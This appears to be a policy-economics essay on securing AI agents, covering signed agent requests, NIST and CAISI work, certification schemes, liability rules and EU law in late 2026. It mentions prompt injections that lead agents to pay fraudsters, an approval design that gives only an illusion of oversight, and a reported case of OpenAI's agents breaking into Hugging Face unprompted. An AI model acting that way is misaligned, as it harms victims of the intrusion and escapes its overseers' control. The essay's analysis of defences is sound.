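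Say it costs an online shop $1,000 a year to check agents' signatures, and the checks would be worth $4,000 if every agent signed. With no other benefit, the shop should wait until 25% of agents sign. If the checking software also saved the shop $600 on something else, the threshold would fall to 10%. If it saved more than $1,000, the shop would adopt it even if no agents signed.

SSH, which encrypts remote logins, did not need to reach a threshold of adoption before it was useful. A company could install it on its own machines and immediately stop an intruder on its network from reading administrators' passwords. A company could likewise use IPsec, which encrypts traffic between networks, to connect two of its own offices.

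Anderson and Moore contrast these protocols with secure versions of DNS, the internet's address book, and of the internet's routing system. The owner of a web address can sign its DNS records, but the signature protects only people whose internet provider checks it. Providers gain little from checking while few owners sign. Secure routing is harder still, because fully checking the path that traffic takes requires networks all along it to cooperate. Engineers had sound designs for both, but no company could get most of the benefit by moving first.

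### Signing an agent's requests

ChatGPT Agent's signed requests have the same difficulty. An agent's operator creates two matching keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. The agent's software uses the secret key to sign details of each request, such as the website's name and the time, and the website checks the signature with the published key. A criminal without the secret key cannot produce a valid signature.

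Signing can even hurt the first agents that do it. Some websites block automated visitors, and an agent that identifies itself honestly is easier to block than one that poses as an ordinary Chrome browser. Six of the 30 agents in Staufer and colleagues' study presented themselves as Chrome. When signing hurts an agent in this way, *a* in the formula is negative for its operator. Websites could change this by rewarding signed agents, for example with fewer puzzles to prove that a visitor is human.

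A company that handles traffic between agents and many websites can also speed up adoption. Cloudflare, which began recognising signed agents in 2025, can check signatures for the websites it protects. Its decision can therefore replace thousands of separate ones, though it also gives Cloudflare considerable influence over which agents reach those sites.

A valid signature shows who sent a request, but not whether a prompt injection caused it. Similarly, Google's Agent2Agent protocol protects the channel between two agents but doesn't verify anything about the agents themselves, such as which model each one runs (Hayum, Egan and Withers, 2026). *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents*, the paper that describes this gap, was written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. It proposes an open identity standard like the one that lets a browser check a website's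 certificate.

Under such a standard, who could vouch for an agent depends on who runs the agent. A model provider can sign a statement that its model produced a response, but it cannot vouch for a framework that the deployer wrote. A cloud platform that runs both the model and the framework can vouch for more. If the manufacturer runs a freely available model on its own computers, it can change any part and misreport what it has done, so outsiders may have nobody to rely on. Hayum and colleagues think it may be hard for such agents to join trusted networks, and suggest this could be an advantage. That difficulty could also push deployers towards the big platforms, which would earn more from the standard than anyone else.

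### Identity inside one company

A company has more to gain from adopting a standard when it controls both the agent and the systems the agent uses. In August 2026, NIST's *Back to the Future* listed existing standards that cover much of this case. OAuth 2.0 lets a program receive a limited, temporary token instead of a person's password, and SPIFFE gives software its own verifiable identity. A manufacturer that uses these standards can cut off one agent without changing any employee's password, even if no other company adopts them.

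The Model Context Protocol uses OAuth for authorisation. An employee logs in and approves access, the login service issues a token for a particular tool, and the tool checks that the token is meant for it. This limits what a thief can do with a stolen token. However, the versions of the protocol published in 2025 made authorisation optional, so a tool with no access checks could still comply. The protocol had spread quickly partly because it required so little of its first users, much as Anderson's theory of platforms would predict.

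Consumer agents are further behind. NIST notes that people often give agents their own passwords, which leaves a business unable to tell the customer from the agent. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops alternatives to passwords, is in the early stages of work on credentials that tie an agent to its user. NIST's staff conclude that the secure method also has to be the easy one. A bank's agent credential must therefore save the customer some trouble from the first day, before most other banks accept it.

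Several groups are writing guidance on agent identity at the same time. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) reached version 1.0 in March. The same month, a community group at the OpenID Foundation, a long-established identity standards body, sent NIST its *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026). Competition between such groups may improve the designs, but it also gives companies that fear choosing the wrong design another reason to delay adopting one.

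### NIST's work by December 2026

NIST could help companies choose, but most of its work on agents is still preparatory. In January 2026 its AI centre, CAISI (2026), issued a request for information on how to measure and improve agent security. CAISI asked about threats, controls, ways to assess a system and ways to limit and monitor agents in use. It also asked whether the law hinders monitoring, where government help was most urgent, and what could be learned from other countries and fields. NIST (2026) set a deadline of 9 March and said the replies would inform voluntary guidelines.

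The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) counts more than 80 substantive replies to NIST's request for information on securing AI agents. It finds that respondents mainly urged extending existing security frameworks rather than building a new regime. NIST's own *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that agents pose new threats and that security concerns slow their adoption. Respondents asked the government to provide implementation guidance, help with information sharing and promote standards.

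NIST started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes three aims: industry-led standards, community-led open-source protocols, and research on security and identity. The first two leave much of the supply to the companies and volunteers who already had mixed reasons to provide it. NIST can bring these groups together but cannot make them adopt the resulting standards and protocols.

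Its identity project has moved slowly. In February, NCCoE's concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asked basic questions, such as whether an agent's identity should expire with its task and how to withdraw its keys. In mid-November the project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invited comments on scope, and staff had yet to draft a project description. They had published a summary of comments, an online collection of resources and two blog posts. The second post, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), discussed design principles.

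CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to the NIST page of that title. The "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which NIST now uses in many places where it used to write "AI".

In October, the renamed centre finished a list of practices with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) contains ten voluntary practices, including monitoring for unexpected activity, keeping evidence, shutting down unwanted activity and notifying the government. The list is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, such as OpenAI in the months before the attack on Hugging Face.

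The list is less useful to the manufacturer because it defines a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take. This definition excludes an agent that pays a fraudster because of a prompt injection, although many of the same practices would help.

In November NIST also released *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), a draft classification of attacks on agents and their remedies, which is open for comment until 18 December. Shared terms would make sellers' test results easier to compare, but the draft contains no measurements of their filters. None of these documents gives an ordinary business a finished test or a certificate for its agent.

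### Where the outside proposals differ

Proposals from American think tanks show how much NIST would still have to decide. CNAS wants NIST to support open identity standards and a shared description of suspicious agent behaviour. The International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE) is more worried about legal uncertainty, so it wants NIST to define which records security requires, and it prefers stable definitions to detailed mandates.

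The America First Policy Institute published its proposals in May, after the deadline for replies. In *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security*, Mahmood (2026) also asks for voluntary guidance for deployers, with stricter advice for high-stakes uses, but wants Congress to set minimum security standards for large AI developers. He suggests that the government supply free monitoring tools to organisations that cannot build their own, so it would pay for some of the control rather than only publish a standard.

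Mahmood argues that AI companies may hesitate to agree on security standards because competition authorities could treat the cooperation as collusion, an obstacle the other two proposals do not emphasise. He asks the authorities to publish guidance permitting such cooperation. He also argues that a company that adopts costly controls alone has less money to keep up with its rivals. A voluntary standard cannot remove that disadvantage unless customers reward the company or its rivals adopt the standard too.

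The largest practical difference is over audit logs. Hayum and colleagues suggest voluntary guidelines under which companies would keep data on agents' behaviour for a minimum period, such as 30 days. Companies would keep only metadata and behavioural signals, and would restrict access to them. Mahmood wants logs to also include transcripts of the model's reasoning. ICLE warns that those transcripts may contain personal information that privacy law protects.

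### Detailed logs and privacy law

A log of the manufacturer's invoice agent might record which employee approved a payment, the supplier's bank details and the text of private emails. The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, requires a company to protect personal data with suitable security measures, which can include logs. It also requires the company to collect no more personal data than it needs and keep it no longer than necessary. Neither requirement specifies which fields the manufacturer may record.

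ICLE gives the example of an American hospital whose agent processes insurance claims. The hospital needs records of the agent's tool calls and reasoning to detect prompt injection and billing errors, but the records can reveal patients' health information. A software company with many customers may have to delete entries in the same log at different times, because each customer's contract may set its own deadline.

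Companies can get into trouble for inadequate safeguards as well as for excessive monitoring. ICLE cites two American cases. The Federal Trade Commission acted against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for using AI surveillance without reasonable safeguards, and ordered the alcohol-delivery company Drizly to delete data that the company no longer needed. In France, the privacy regulator fined an Amazon warehouse company €32 million for monitoring employees excessively, and a court later reduced the fine to €15 million.

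Legal doubt can stop a company from buying a logging system that would otherwise pay for itself. Suppose the system costs €20,000 a year and prevents €25,000 of expected losses. If there is also a 10% chance each year that a regulator will object, at a cost of €80,000, the expected cost rises to €28,000 and the company doesn't buy it. If a clear official definition reduced that chance to 2%, the expected cost would be €21,600 and the company would buy it. ICLE's request to NIST rests on this reasoning, though an American definition would help in Europe only if European regulators accepted it.

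Legal doubt is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Hayum and colleagues note that some business customers want AI companies to store none of their data, and that providers promise this as a selling point. Those customers might refuse even plainly lawful logs. Privacy law also seems an unlikely reason that so many of Wei's volunteer projects kept no record of security events. Most of ICLE's evidence on how uncertainty delays spending comes from other kinds of investment, so the size of the effect on spending for agent logs is unknown.

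Some of the conflict would remain under any definition. The manufacturer could record that its agent paid $9,900 to a certain supplier at 14:02 and leave out the email that led to the payment, but an investigator would then see what happened and not how the fraudster persuaded the agent. Keeping the email for a short time with tighter access is a reasonable compromise, but thirty days may be too short if the real supplier complains about an unpaid invoice only after two months. For comparison, the EU's AI Act requires organisations using high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months, subject to data protection law.

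### Lists of controls and lists of risks

Until NIST finishes something more specific, deployers can use lists from other public bodies and from volunteers. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which CISA and allied agencies published in May 2026, is the closest to a minimum list for ordinary deployers. It advises keeping agents to low-risk tasks and rechecking their permissions while they run, and a small company can turn this advice into questions for a seller. The advice is free to the company because the six agencies paid for the expertise. But a seller can answer "yes" to every question without showing how well its controls work.

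For example, Hayum and colleagues describe an agent that takes 50 actions and shows a person three of them, which creates only an illusion of oversight. A checklist that asks merely for human approval would pass this product. It would also pass one that sends so many requests that people stop reading them, and NIST suggests that no standard may yet exist for that problem. A useful standard for approval gates would specify which actions need approval and what the approver must see, and would require a measurement of how many bad requests people catch.

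OWASP, a non-profit organisation best known for its list of common flaws in web applications, published a *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December 2025. It lists risks rather than controls, including attackers redirecting an agent's goals, agents misusing tools, and agents abusing the identities and privileges people give them. Developers can use such a list to decide what to test, and volunteers can revise it faster than government agencies usually revise their guidance.

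However, a seller can advertise that its product "covers" all ten risks on the OWASP list after testing each only lightly. OWASP does not certify products, so a buyer would still need to see the tests. Its volunteers also cannot know how often each risk causes losses, because companies report few incidents. A deployer with a limited budget should therefore use the list to look for gaps, and examine its own operations to decide which to close first.

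### When certificates attract the wrong sellers

A certificate could spare each buyer that work, but it helps only if it is easier for good sellers to get than for bad ones. The economist Benjamin Edelman tested this in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2006), using independent ratings of website safety. Sites certified by TRUSTe, then the best-known privacy seal, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified sites.

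Edelman's explanation was that TRUSTe checked applicants too lightly. A seal could help a dubious shop a lot by making it look respectable, but a well-known shop had little need for one. Suppose 5% of 1,000 websites are dubious. If 60% of those apply but only 20% of the honest ones do, and every applicant passes, 30 of the 220 certified sites are dubious, or nearly 14%. Only 20 of the 780 sites without a seal are dubious, or less than 3%, so a buyer who prefers certified sites would be choosing the riskier group.

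If the certifier instead rejected 90% of dubious applicants and no honest ones, only three of 193 certified sites would be dubious, or about 1.6%. Among real seals, Edelman found that BBBOnline, a rival with somewhat stricter requirements, appeared to have a little positive value. Certificates can therefore be useful in principle, but a lax one can be worse than having none.

Light checking is especially likely when the seller chooses and pays the examiner. Anderson described this problem with the Common Criteria, an international scheme under which laboratories evaluate the security of products such as operating systems and smart cards. In an earlier American scheme, the government evaluated products that it might buy itself. Under the Common Criteria, the seller pays and can look for the most lenient laboratory, so a laboratory that fails too many products risks losing customers.

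A Common Criteria certificate can also cover less than buyers think. Microsoft's Windows 2000 received one in 2002 under a profile that assumed well-managed, non-hostile users and attackers who made only casual attempts. Even if the certificate was accurate under those conditions, it was weak evidence of how secure a computer would be when connected to the internet. Sellers had a reason to advertise the assurance level they had reached more prominently than the assumptions behind it.

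Some products benefited from the Common Criteria name without being certified. In 2008 Anderson and two Cambridge colleagues, Saar Drimer and Steven Murdoch, showed that they could tap card details and PINs from two payment terminals common in Britain, using little more than a paper clip or a needle. The industry had described terminals like these as "Common Criteria Evaluated", but no government body had certified them under the scheme, and the evaluation reports were secret. Such cases show why a buyer needs to know which laboratory tested a product, what it assumed and what it found, though they don't show that certified products are generally worse.

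### Two certificates that agent companies can buy

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. A company that wants the certificate pays an auditing firm to examine things such as its policies, its risk assessments and who is responsible for what. The auditors normally return every year and repeat the full audit every three years.

This could help the manufacturer identify a supplier that has at least assigned somebody to deal with incidents. It is weak evidence of whether that supplier's injection filter catches attacks, because the audit covers the organisation and not the filter. Organisations may also fail to follow good procedures day to day. ICLE cites an analysis that measured organisations in 27 large Singapore enforcement cases against ISO/IEC 27001, a similar standard for information security. Logging and monitoring were among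 the controls they most often failed. The analysis covered only organisations already in trouble with the regulator, so it cannot show whether certified firms do better than others.

AIUC-1, which the start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company introduced in 2025, comes closer to testing the agent itself. It covers areas such as security, privacy, safety and reliability. The agent's seller again pays for the examination, which combines an audit of the seller's controls with attempts to make the agent misbehave. The certificate lasts a year, and the seller must repeat the technical tests at least every three months to keep it.

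Quarterly tests are clearly better than an annual review of documents, but three months is a long time to rely on one test of an injection filter. The seller may change the model or connect a new tool the day after a test, and attackers can adapt at any time. Test results also depend heavily on whether testers write new attacks or reuse old ones, as CAISI found with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A deployer can also make a certified agent less safe by giving it broader permissions than the tested version had.

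The company behind AIUC-1 also arranges insurance for agents, and its insurance business suffers if certified agents cause expensive losses. This gives it a reason to test strictly that Common Criteria laboratories lack. But it also earns money from wider use of its certificate, and a few years without a large claim could be due to luck rather than strict tests.

A pass or fail result leaves out much of what a buyer needs to know. A certificate would be more useful if it listed the version of the agent, its tools and permissions, the date of the latest test and the share of new attacks that succeeded. The buyer could then see, for example, that an invoice agent had passed without access to a bank account. If buyers paid the examiner together, the seller could no longer pick a lenient one, but buyers could free-ride on shared tests as easily as on free software.

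## Regulation and liability

Buyers who share a test can free-ride on one another because nobody makes them pay for it. A government can make them pay, or it can require the control itself, which no voluntary standard does. *The Economics of Cybersecurity* (Moore, 2010) compares four government instruments: safety rules that apply before harm occurs, liability afterward, compulsory disclosure, and duties on intermediaries such as internet providers and card networks.

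### What each instrument asks of the regulator

*Safety rules* can make a company pay for protection that mostly benefits others. A law could require the manufacturer to put an approval gate on every message that gives out bank details, which would give its customers the $25,000 of protection that the company had declined to buy. But the regulator has to know that the gate costs about $40,000, because at $70,000 the rule would waste money. It also has to know what the gate would cost at each of the thousands of firms the rule covers.

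Regulators often avoid that problem by requiring procedures rather than particular technology. For example, a 1999 American law led regulators to require banks to have a written security programme and assess their risks. Officials can check such documents fairly easily, and the requirement doesn't go out of date when technology changes. However, a firm can comply by writing a policy that nobody follows. Moore called this kind of security regulation "at best a qualified failure".

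*Liability* addresses harm to outsiders without the government needing to know what a gate costs. If the manufacturer had to compensate its customers in full, it would buy the gate, because the $55,000 benefit would exceed the $40,000 cost. Partial compensation could also be enough, since the gate pays for itself once the manufacturer expects to bear $10,000 of its customers' $25,000 in losses, or 40%. But a court has to establish who caused a loss and how large it was, and companies can avoid paying by hiding the cause, disclaiming liability in a contract or having too little money.

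Moore opposed making software companies liable for every flaw, because they would write less new software and students might stop contributing to free projects. Even careful developers miss bugs, so liability might not make software secure. Moore cites legal scholars who found that rules and liability work best together. But rules work badly when regulators don't know how much harm to expect, and liability works badly when firms often escape it. Moore thought security had both problems, which strengthened the case for disclosure.

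*Compulsory disclosure* addresses missing information. Since 1986, American law has required manufacturers to report the toxic chemicals they release, and Moore credits the published figures with reducing those releases. A similar rule for agents might require reports of fraudulent payments, the money lost and the controls in use at the time. Buyers could then learn from thousands of firms' experience. Voluntary sharing is a weak substitute. Security companies that removed fraudulent websites kept their lists from one another, which made the response much slower.

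To require disclosure, a regulator needs to know little beyond what to count. But a company can evade the duty by not looking for incidents, because a deployer that keeps no audit log may honestly have nothing to report. Disclosure also does less for strangers than for customers, who can take their business elsewhere.

*Duties on intermediaries* are useful when the wrongdoer is out of reach. A fraudster abroad will probably never repay the manufacturer, but a platform or bank might be able to stop the payment. In 2010 internet providers were similarly well placed to detect customers' computers that attackers had taken over, but helping those customers cost more than ignoring the problem. Moore proposed exempting providers from liability if they acted on a warning and making them pay if they ignored it, perhaps a fixed penalty for each machine.

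The law could require a platform to pause an agent soon after a credible report that somebody has hijacked it. The regulator would have to know which company can see the harm and stop it. A platform could limit its legal risk by refusing small or unusual customers, and a deployer could avoid the duty by running a free model on its own computers.

### Card fraud under opposite rules

Disputed cash withdrawals are one historical test of how liability affects fraud. US federal rules limit a customer's loss to $50 if they report a lost card within two business days. Anderson found that American banks, which had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless they could prove the customer wrong, suffered less fraud than British banks, which made customers prove their claims.

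Suppose faults in a bank's machines cause £1 million of false withdrawals a year, and a £400,000 repair would prevent 80% of them. A bank that refunds every customer would save £800,000 in refunds, so it makes the repair. A bank that refunds only one customer in ten would save £80,000, so it does not.

A refund rule could also encourage customers to make false claims. In *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993), Anderson cited an estimate that such claims cost the average American bank about $15,000 a year. If that was roughly right, they cost a bank little compared with running its security.

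The comparison between British and American banks lacks matching national figures. British banks reported £440 million of payment fraud for 2009, but Moore complained that American banks kept their online losses secret. The countries also differed in their customers, criminals and card technology. The evidence is therefore stronger for liability changing how carefully banks spend than for it reducing fraud by any particular amount.

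Liability can also shift between companies without reaching the one best able to prevent the loss. In America, banks traditionally paid for card fraud in shops, while merchants paid for it online. The card industry then made merchants liable if they broke its security rules. After a breach that affected 46 million cardholders, the retailer TJX agreed to pay $40.9 million to reimburse banks, or about 89 cents per cardholder. Merchants complained that the rules mainly let banks pass on their losses.

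Agents raise the same question about who has to prove what. OpenAI's terms for Dots, which make users liable for the agent's transactions, are closer to the old British rule than to the American one. The American protection may not help those users, because it generally excludes payments made by someone the customer has given the means to pay, and it's unclear how that exclusion applies to software. It also covers only consumers, so it wouldn't protect the manufacturer.

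### Breach notices and identity theft

California passed a law in 2002 that requires organisations to tell people when someone has stolen their personal data. By 2010, 44 states had such laws. Because the states acted at different times, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti could compare changes in identity theft in states that had just adopted a law with changes in states that had not. If reported thefts rose by 4% in the states with a new law and 10% in the others, the researchers would attribute the difference to the laws.

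Moore describes an early version of the study, which used reports to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from 2002 to 2007 and found a small but statistically significant reduction in identity theft. In the version published in 2011, which used data up to 2009, the three researchers estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average.

The study has three weaknesses, so the true effect could be larger or smaller. Victims often don't know how a thief got their details, so it is hard to separate thefts that followed a breach from those that began with a stolen wallet. Notices may also prompt more people to check their accounts and report thefts, which would hide some of the improvement. States that adopted laws early may also have been taking other measures against fraud.

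A reduction of 6.1% may still be worthwhile, because sending notices is cheap compared with rebuilding a company's security. Notices also let victims protect themselves, for example by closing an account. That would be more useful after an agent leaks bank details than after it makes an irreversible payment, when the customer can do little to limit the loss.

Breach notices also provide evidence for enforcing other laws. Moore reports that the FTC learned of many security failures from them and then took action against some of the companies. For agents, a notification law would work better alongside a duty to keep logs, because without logs investigators may not be able to tell a prompt injection from an employee's mistake.

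### What European law requires in December 2026

The EU's *AI Act* applies its strictest duties to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The stated reasons include delays in preparing technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard, on quality management.

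Once the duties begin, a high-risk system must record events automatically, resist attempts to manipulate it, and let people oversee and stop it. Deployers must assign competent people to supervise it and keep its logs for at least six months. These duties come close to requiring an audit log and a stop function, but they do not amount to requiring an approval gate on every important action, because a trained supervisor with a stop button might be enough.

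An agent that only pays invoices is not on the high-risk list, but its use could change. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that a company that changes a system's intended purpose can take on a provider's duties. If the manufacturer adapted its invoice agent to rank job applicants, it might itself have to meet the requirements for a high-risk product. A provider also cannot rely on terms of service that exclude high-risk uses if its advertising promotes them. The law firm Freshfields notes that splitting a task among linked agents would not avoid high-risk status either. The guidelines were published in May as a draft and do not bind the courts.

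A company could avoid the duties for some time by selling its agent before they take effect. The Act will cover high-risk systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly, or if public authorities are meant to use them, in which case the deadline is August 2030. This exception may help agents less than other software, because companies update agents often. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that it is hard to tell when an agent's changing behaviour amounts to a substantial modification. The paper also treats keeping an agent's privileges to a minimum, through limits outside the model, as part of the cybersecurity challenge.

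Some parts of the Act already apply. Companies must tell people when they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious, so an agent that negotiates with a supplier by email may have to identify itself. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them and report serious incidents. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned systems that can predictably produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, unless the provider has adequate safeguards. The regulation lists prompt filters as an example of such a safeguard, but the ban does not cover payments.

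The *Cyber Resilience Act* covers software and connected devices sold in the EU. According to *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026), its reporting duties apply from 11 September 2026 and most of its other requirements from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers must now send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a flaw in their product, followed by fuller reports. From December 2027, they must also provide secure default settings, protection against unauthorised access, security updates and records of relevant activity, although users can turn the records off.

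An agent that runs on the customer's computer is likely to fall under this law. One that the customer uses only through a website may not, unless it is part of a product that depends on it. It is unclear whether a prompt injection counts as exploiting a flaw in the product, and Mayoral-Vilches deliberately leaves that question aside. If it doesn't count, companies might have to report a stolen password database but not an invoice that tricked hundreds of agents into paying.

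The new *Product Liability Directive* will apply to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software, and an injured person does not have to prove that the maker was careless. If a company refuses to hand over relevant evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. Free software developed outside a business is exempt.

Under the directive, individuals can claim compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for property used only for work or data used professionally. A consumer whose agent destroys family photographs might have a claim. The manufacturer could not use the directive to recover the $50,000 its agent paid to a fraudster, though it might have a claim under its contract or national law.

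| Law | Position on 5 December 2026 | Agent controls it requires |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, most agents | Mostly applies | Telling people that they are dealing with an AI |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Starts in December 2027 or August 2028 | Logs, human oversight, a way to stop the system, resistance to attack |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting applies; most other duties start in December 2027 | Access controls, secure defaults, activity records, updates |
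| Product Liability Directive | Applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026 | None by name; makers pay for some harm from defects |

None of these laws specifically requires a spending limit or a way to undo an agent's actions, the two controls that deployers most often seem to build themselves.

### Singapore and the United States

Singapore published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It advises companies to limit an agent's access to tools and data, decide in advance which actions need a person's approval, and test and monitor the agent. Its advice is closer to the nine controls than the EU's laws are, but it is voluntary. A company that ignores it may still be responsible for harm under Singapore's ordinary laws.

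The US federal government relies mostly on voluntary guidance, including NIST's, and on laws that are not specific to agents. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and since 2005 it has occasionally used this power against companies that lacked reasonable security. A company may therefore learn what counts as reasonable only after something has gone wrong.

States have gone further. Since January 2026, a California law has barred companies that develop, modify or use an AI system from defending themselves in court by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute that the harm was foreseeable or that the system caused it. The law does not require any particular safety control. But in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, so companies cannot be sure which state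 rules will survive.

A company that moves abroad may still have to follow stricter laws in the places where it sells. The amended AI Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies to providers that sell in the EU wherever they are based. A California company that sells agents in the EU may therefore include the logging the Act requires in its product everywhere, if maintaining two versions would cost more.

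### Making deployers pay for expected harm

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, make a broad case for liability. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work. They expect AI to make work very cheap while checking it remains expensive, because people's time and experience are limited. In a simple version of their model, the cost of checking a task is

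*c* = *wt* / *S*,

where *w* is the checker's wage, *t* is how long the result takes to become clear and *S* is the checker's experience. Someone can compare an invoice with an order in a minute, but it may take years to find out whether an agent negotiated a good supply contract.

A deployer will pay for a check only if it costs less than the deployer gains from it. Suppose paying an engineer €400 to check an agent's design for a machine part would reduce expected harm by €800. If the deployer bears only 30% of that harm, the check would save it €240, so it skips the check. If liability makes the deployer bear more than half, it pays the engineer. Liability therefore creates demand for checks, and deployers can look for the cheapest way to do them.

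Catalini and colleagues propose that commercial agents above a certain level of autonomy should come with financial guarantees, such as compulsory insurance or capital held in reserve. The guarantee would grow with the agent's scale and the harm it could cause. They only sketch this part of their model and do not estimate how large the guarantees should be. They concede that private companies may be unable to insure the most extreme harms from very advanced AI.

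Liability gives firms much less reason to spend on security when they are too small to pay damages in full. In the Gordon–Loeb example, the small firm with only €50,000 of its own to lose would spend about €68,100 on security if it also had to pay for strangers' losses. If it could pay at most €200,000 in damages before going bankrupt, it would spend only about €12,400. A compulsory guarantee could close much of this gap, provided somebody checked the firm's controls before issuing it.

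*Harm that nobody can trace* is a harder problem. If an agent leaks a customer's bank details and a criminal uses them two years later, the customer may not know which of a dozen companies was responsible. Courts could in principle multiply damages. If victims could trace one leak in four, a company that paid four times the loss for each traced leak would pay, on average, for all the harm its leaks caused. However, fourfold damages would bankrupt more small firms, and companies whose good logs made their leaks easier to trace would pay more than those with poor logs.

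A better approach is to give deployers a financial reason to keep records. A court could presume that a deployer was at fault if it failed to keep a log the law required, much as the Product Liability Directive treats companies that withhold evidence. In a case like the runaway orders between the manufacturer's and supplier's agents, this would have helped only if both kept logs that investigators could combine. Where no single agent caused the harm, a joint rule for everyone in the marketplace would probably work better than trying to find one party to blame.

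The argument is also weaker for deployers that cannot change the model. The manufacturer cannot train its agent to ignore hidden instructions, but it can narrow the agent's permissions, cap its payments, choose another provider or stop using the agent, so liability would still have some use. If the provider could prevent the harm more cheaply, though, the manufacturer would have to bargain for that work or pass some of its losses back to the provider. Large deployers might manage this, but a small one usually has to accept the provider's standard terms.

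Shared liability could match each company's responsibility to what it controls. A provider might pay if its model proved much easier to hijack than it had claimed, and a deployer might pay if it gave an invoice agent access to the payroll. But every large loss could start a dispute over which failure mattered most. Rules that apply only to deployers are also risky, because a weak rule might lead providers to do less about safety.

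### When a certificate outlives its meaning

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a company must assess a product before selling it, and many companies can do the assessment themselves. Mayoral-Vilches argues that AI agents which attack other products will make this assessment nearly meaningless. The law doesn't demand flawless software. It requires a process for finding and fixing flaws, which Mayoral-Vilches thinks depends on four assumptions:

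- Finding flaws takes scarce human skill.
- A company can know a product's exploitable flaws when it goes on sale.
- Attacks are rare enough to notice and report.
- Companies can fix flaws before attackers use them.

If only the first assumption fails, companies can cope by fixing the most dangerous flaws first. Failures of the other three are more serious. The week after a product passes its assessment, an agent might find a serious flaw in it, at about $100 per attempt. The product is then no longer safe even though it has not changed, so a more careful assessment would not have helped.

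Mayoral-Vilches cites data on 3,549 pairs of flaws and attacks, in which the median time from a flaw's disclosure to its first exploitation fell from 771 days in 2018 to 5.3 in 2023 and zero in 2025. These figures probably overstate the danger for an average product, because they leave out flaws that nobody exploits. If the years are years of disclosure, the figures also leave out slow attacks on recent flaws, which have not happened yet. Even so, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to, so it is reasonable to expect cheap automated attacks.

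The best reply is that manufacturers still have legal duties after certification. They must update their risk assessment where appropriate, deal with flaws without delay and supply security updates throughout a declared support period. A manufacturer can therefore be in breach if its product becomes dangerous after certification and it does nothing. On this view, the certificate is useful even though the product may become unsafe later.

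Mayoral-Vilches quotes these continuing duties but does not think people can carry them out fast enough. Mayoral-Vilches proposes continuous checking by defensive agents, and tests it on a humanoid robot and a robotic lawnmower. The author works for Alias Robotics, which builds such agents and so has a commercial interest in the remedy. Two robots are also too few to justify requiring this defence for every product. Regulators could more easily require companies to retest the controls most likely to weaken, such as injection filters, and to publish the date of the latest test. A payment cap would need retesting mainly when its software or connections changed.

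### Who can afford to comply

Much of the cost of retesting is the same whether a product has 20 customers or 20,000. In a study for the European Commission, Renda and colleagues (2021) estimated that a company without a quality-management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and €71,400 a year to maintain it. Spreading the midpoint of the setup cost over five years and adding maintenance gives about €124,000 a year. That is about €6,200 per customer for a seller with 20 customers and €6 for one with 20,000.

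Costs like these could push customers towards large platforms, which already have the advantage of bundling controls. The GDPR, Europe's privacy law, offers some evidence. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) found in *Privacy and Market Concentration* that websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for EU visitors a week after it took effect. The websites mostly kept the biggest suppliers, and market concentration rose by 17%. Both changes had faded by the end of 2018, perhaps partly because enforcement was light, so the study does not show that such effects are permanent.

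The 2026 amendments to the AI Act reduce some of the burden on smaller companies. All small and medium-sized firms can now use a simpler quality-management system that was previously limited to the very smallest. Companies slightly above that size also face lower maximum fines. For one with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum for breaking most high-risk duties falls from €15 million to €3 million. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU mainly bought itself time. The delay lets small companies wait for finished standards instead of paying lawyers to guess what the Act requires, but it also leaves the public without the Act's protection for longer.

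Liability can favour large companies too. Catalini and colleagues expect scarce experts to gather at a few firms with enough capital to accept liability for their agents' work. A start-up with a safer agent might then have to sell through one of those firms because customers doubt the start-up could pay for a serious mistake.

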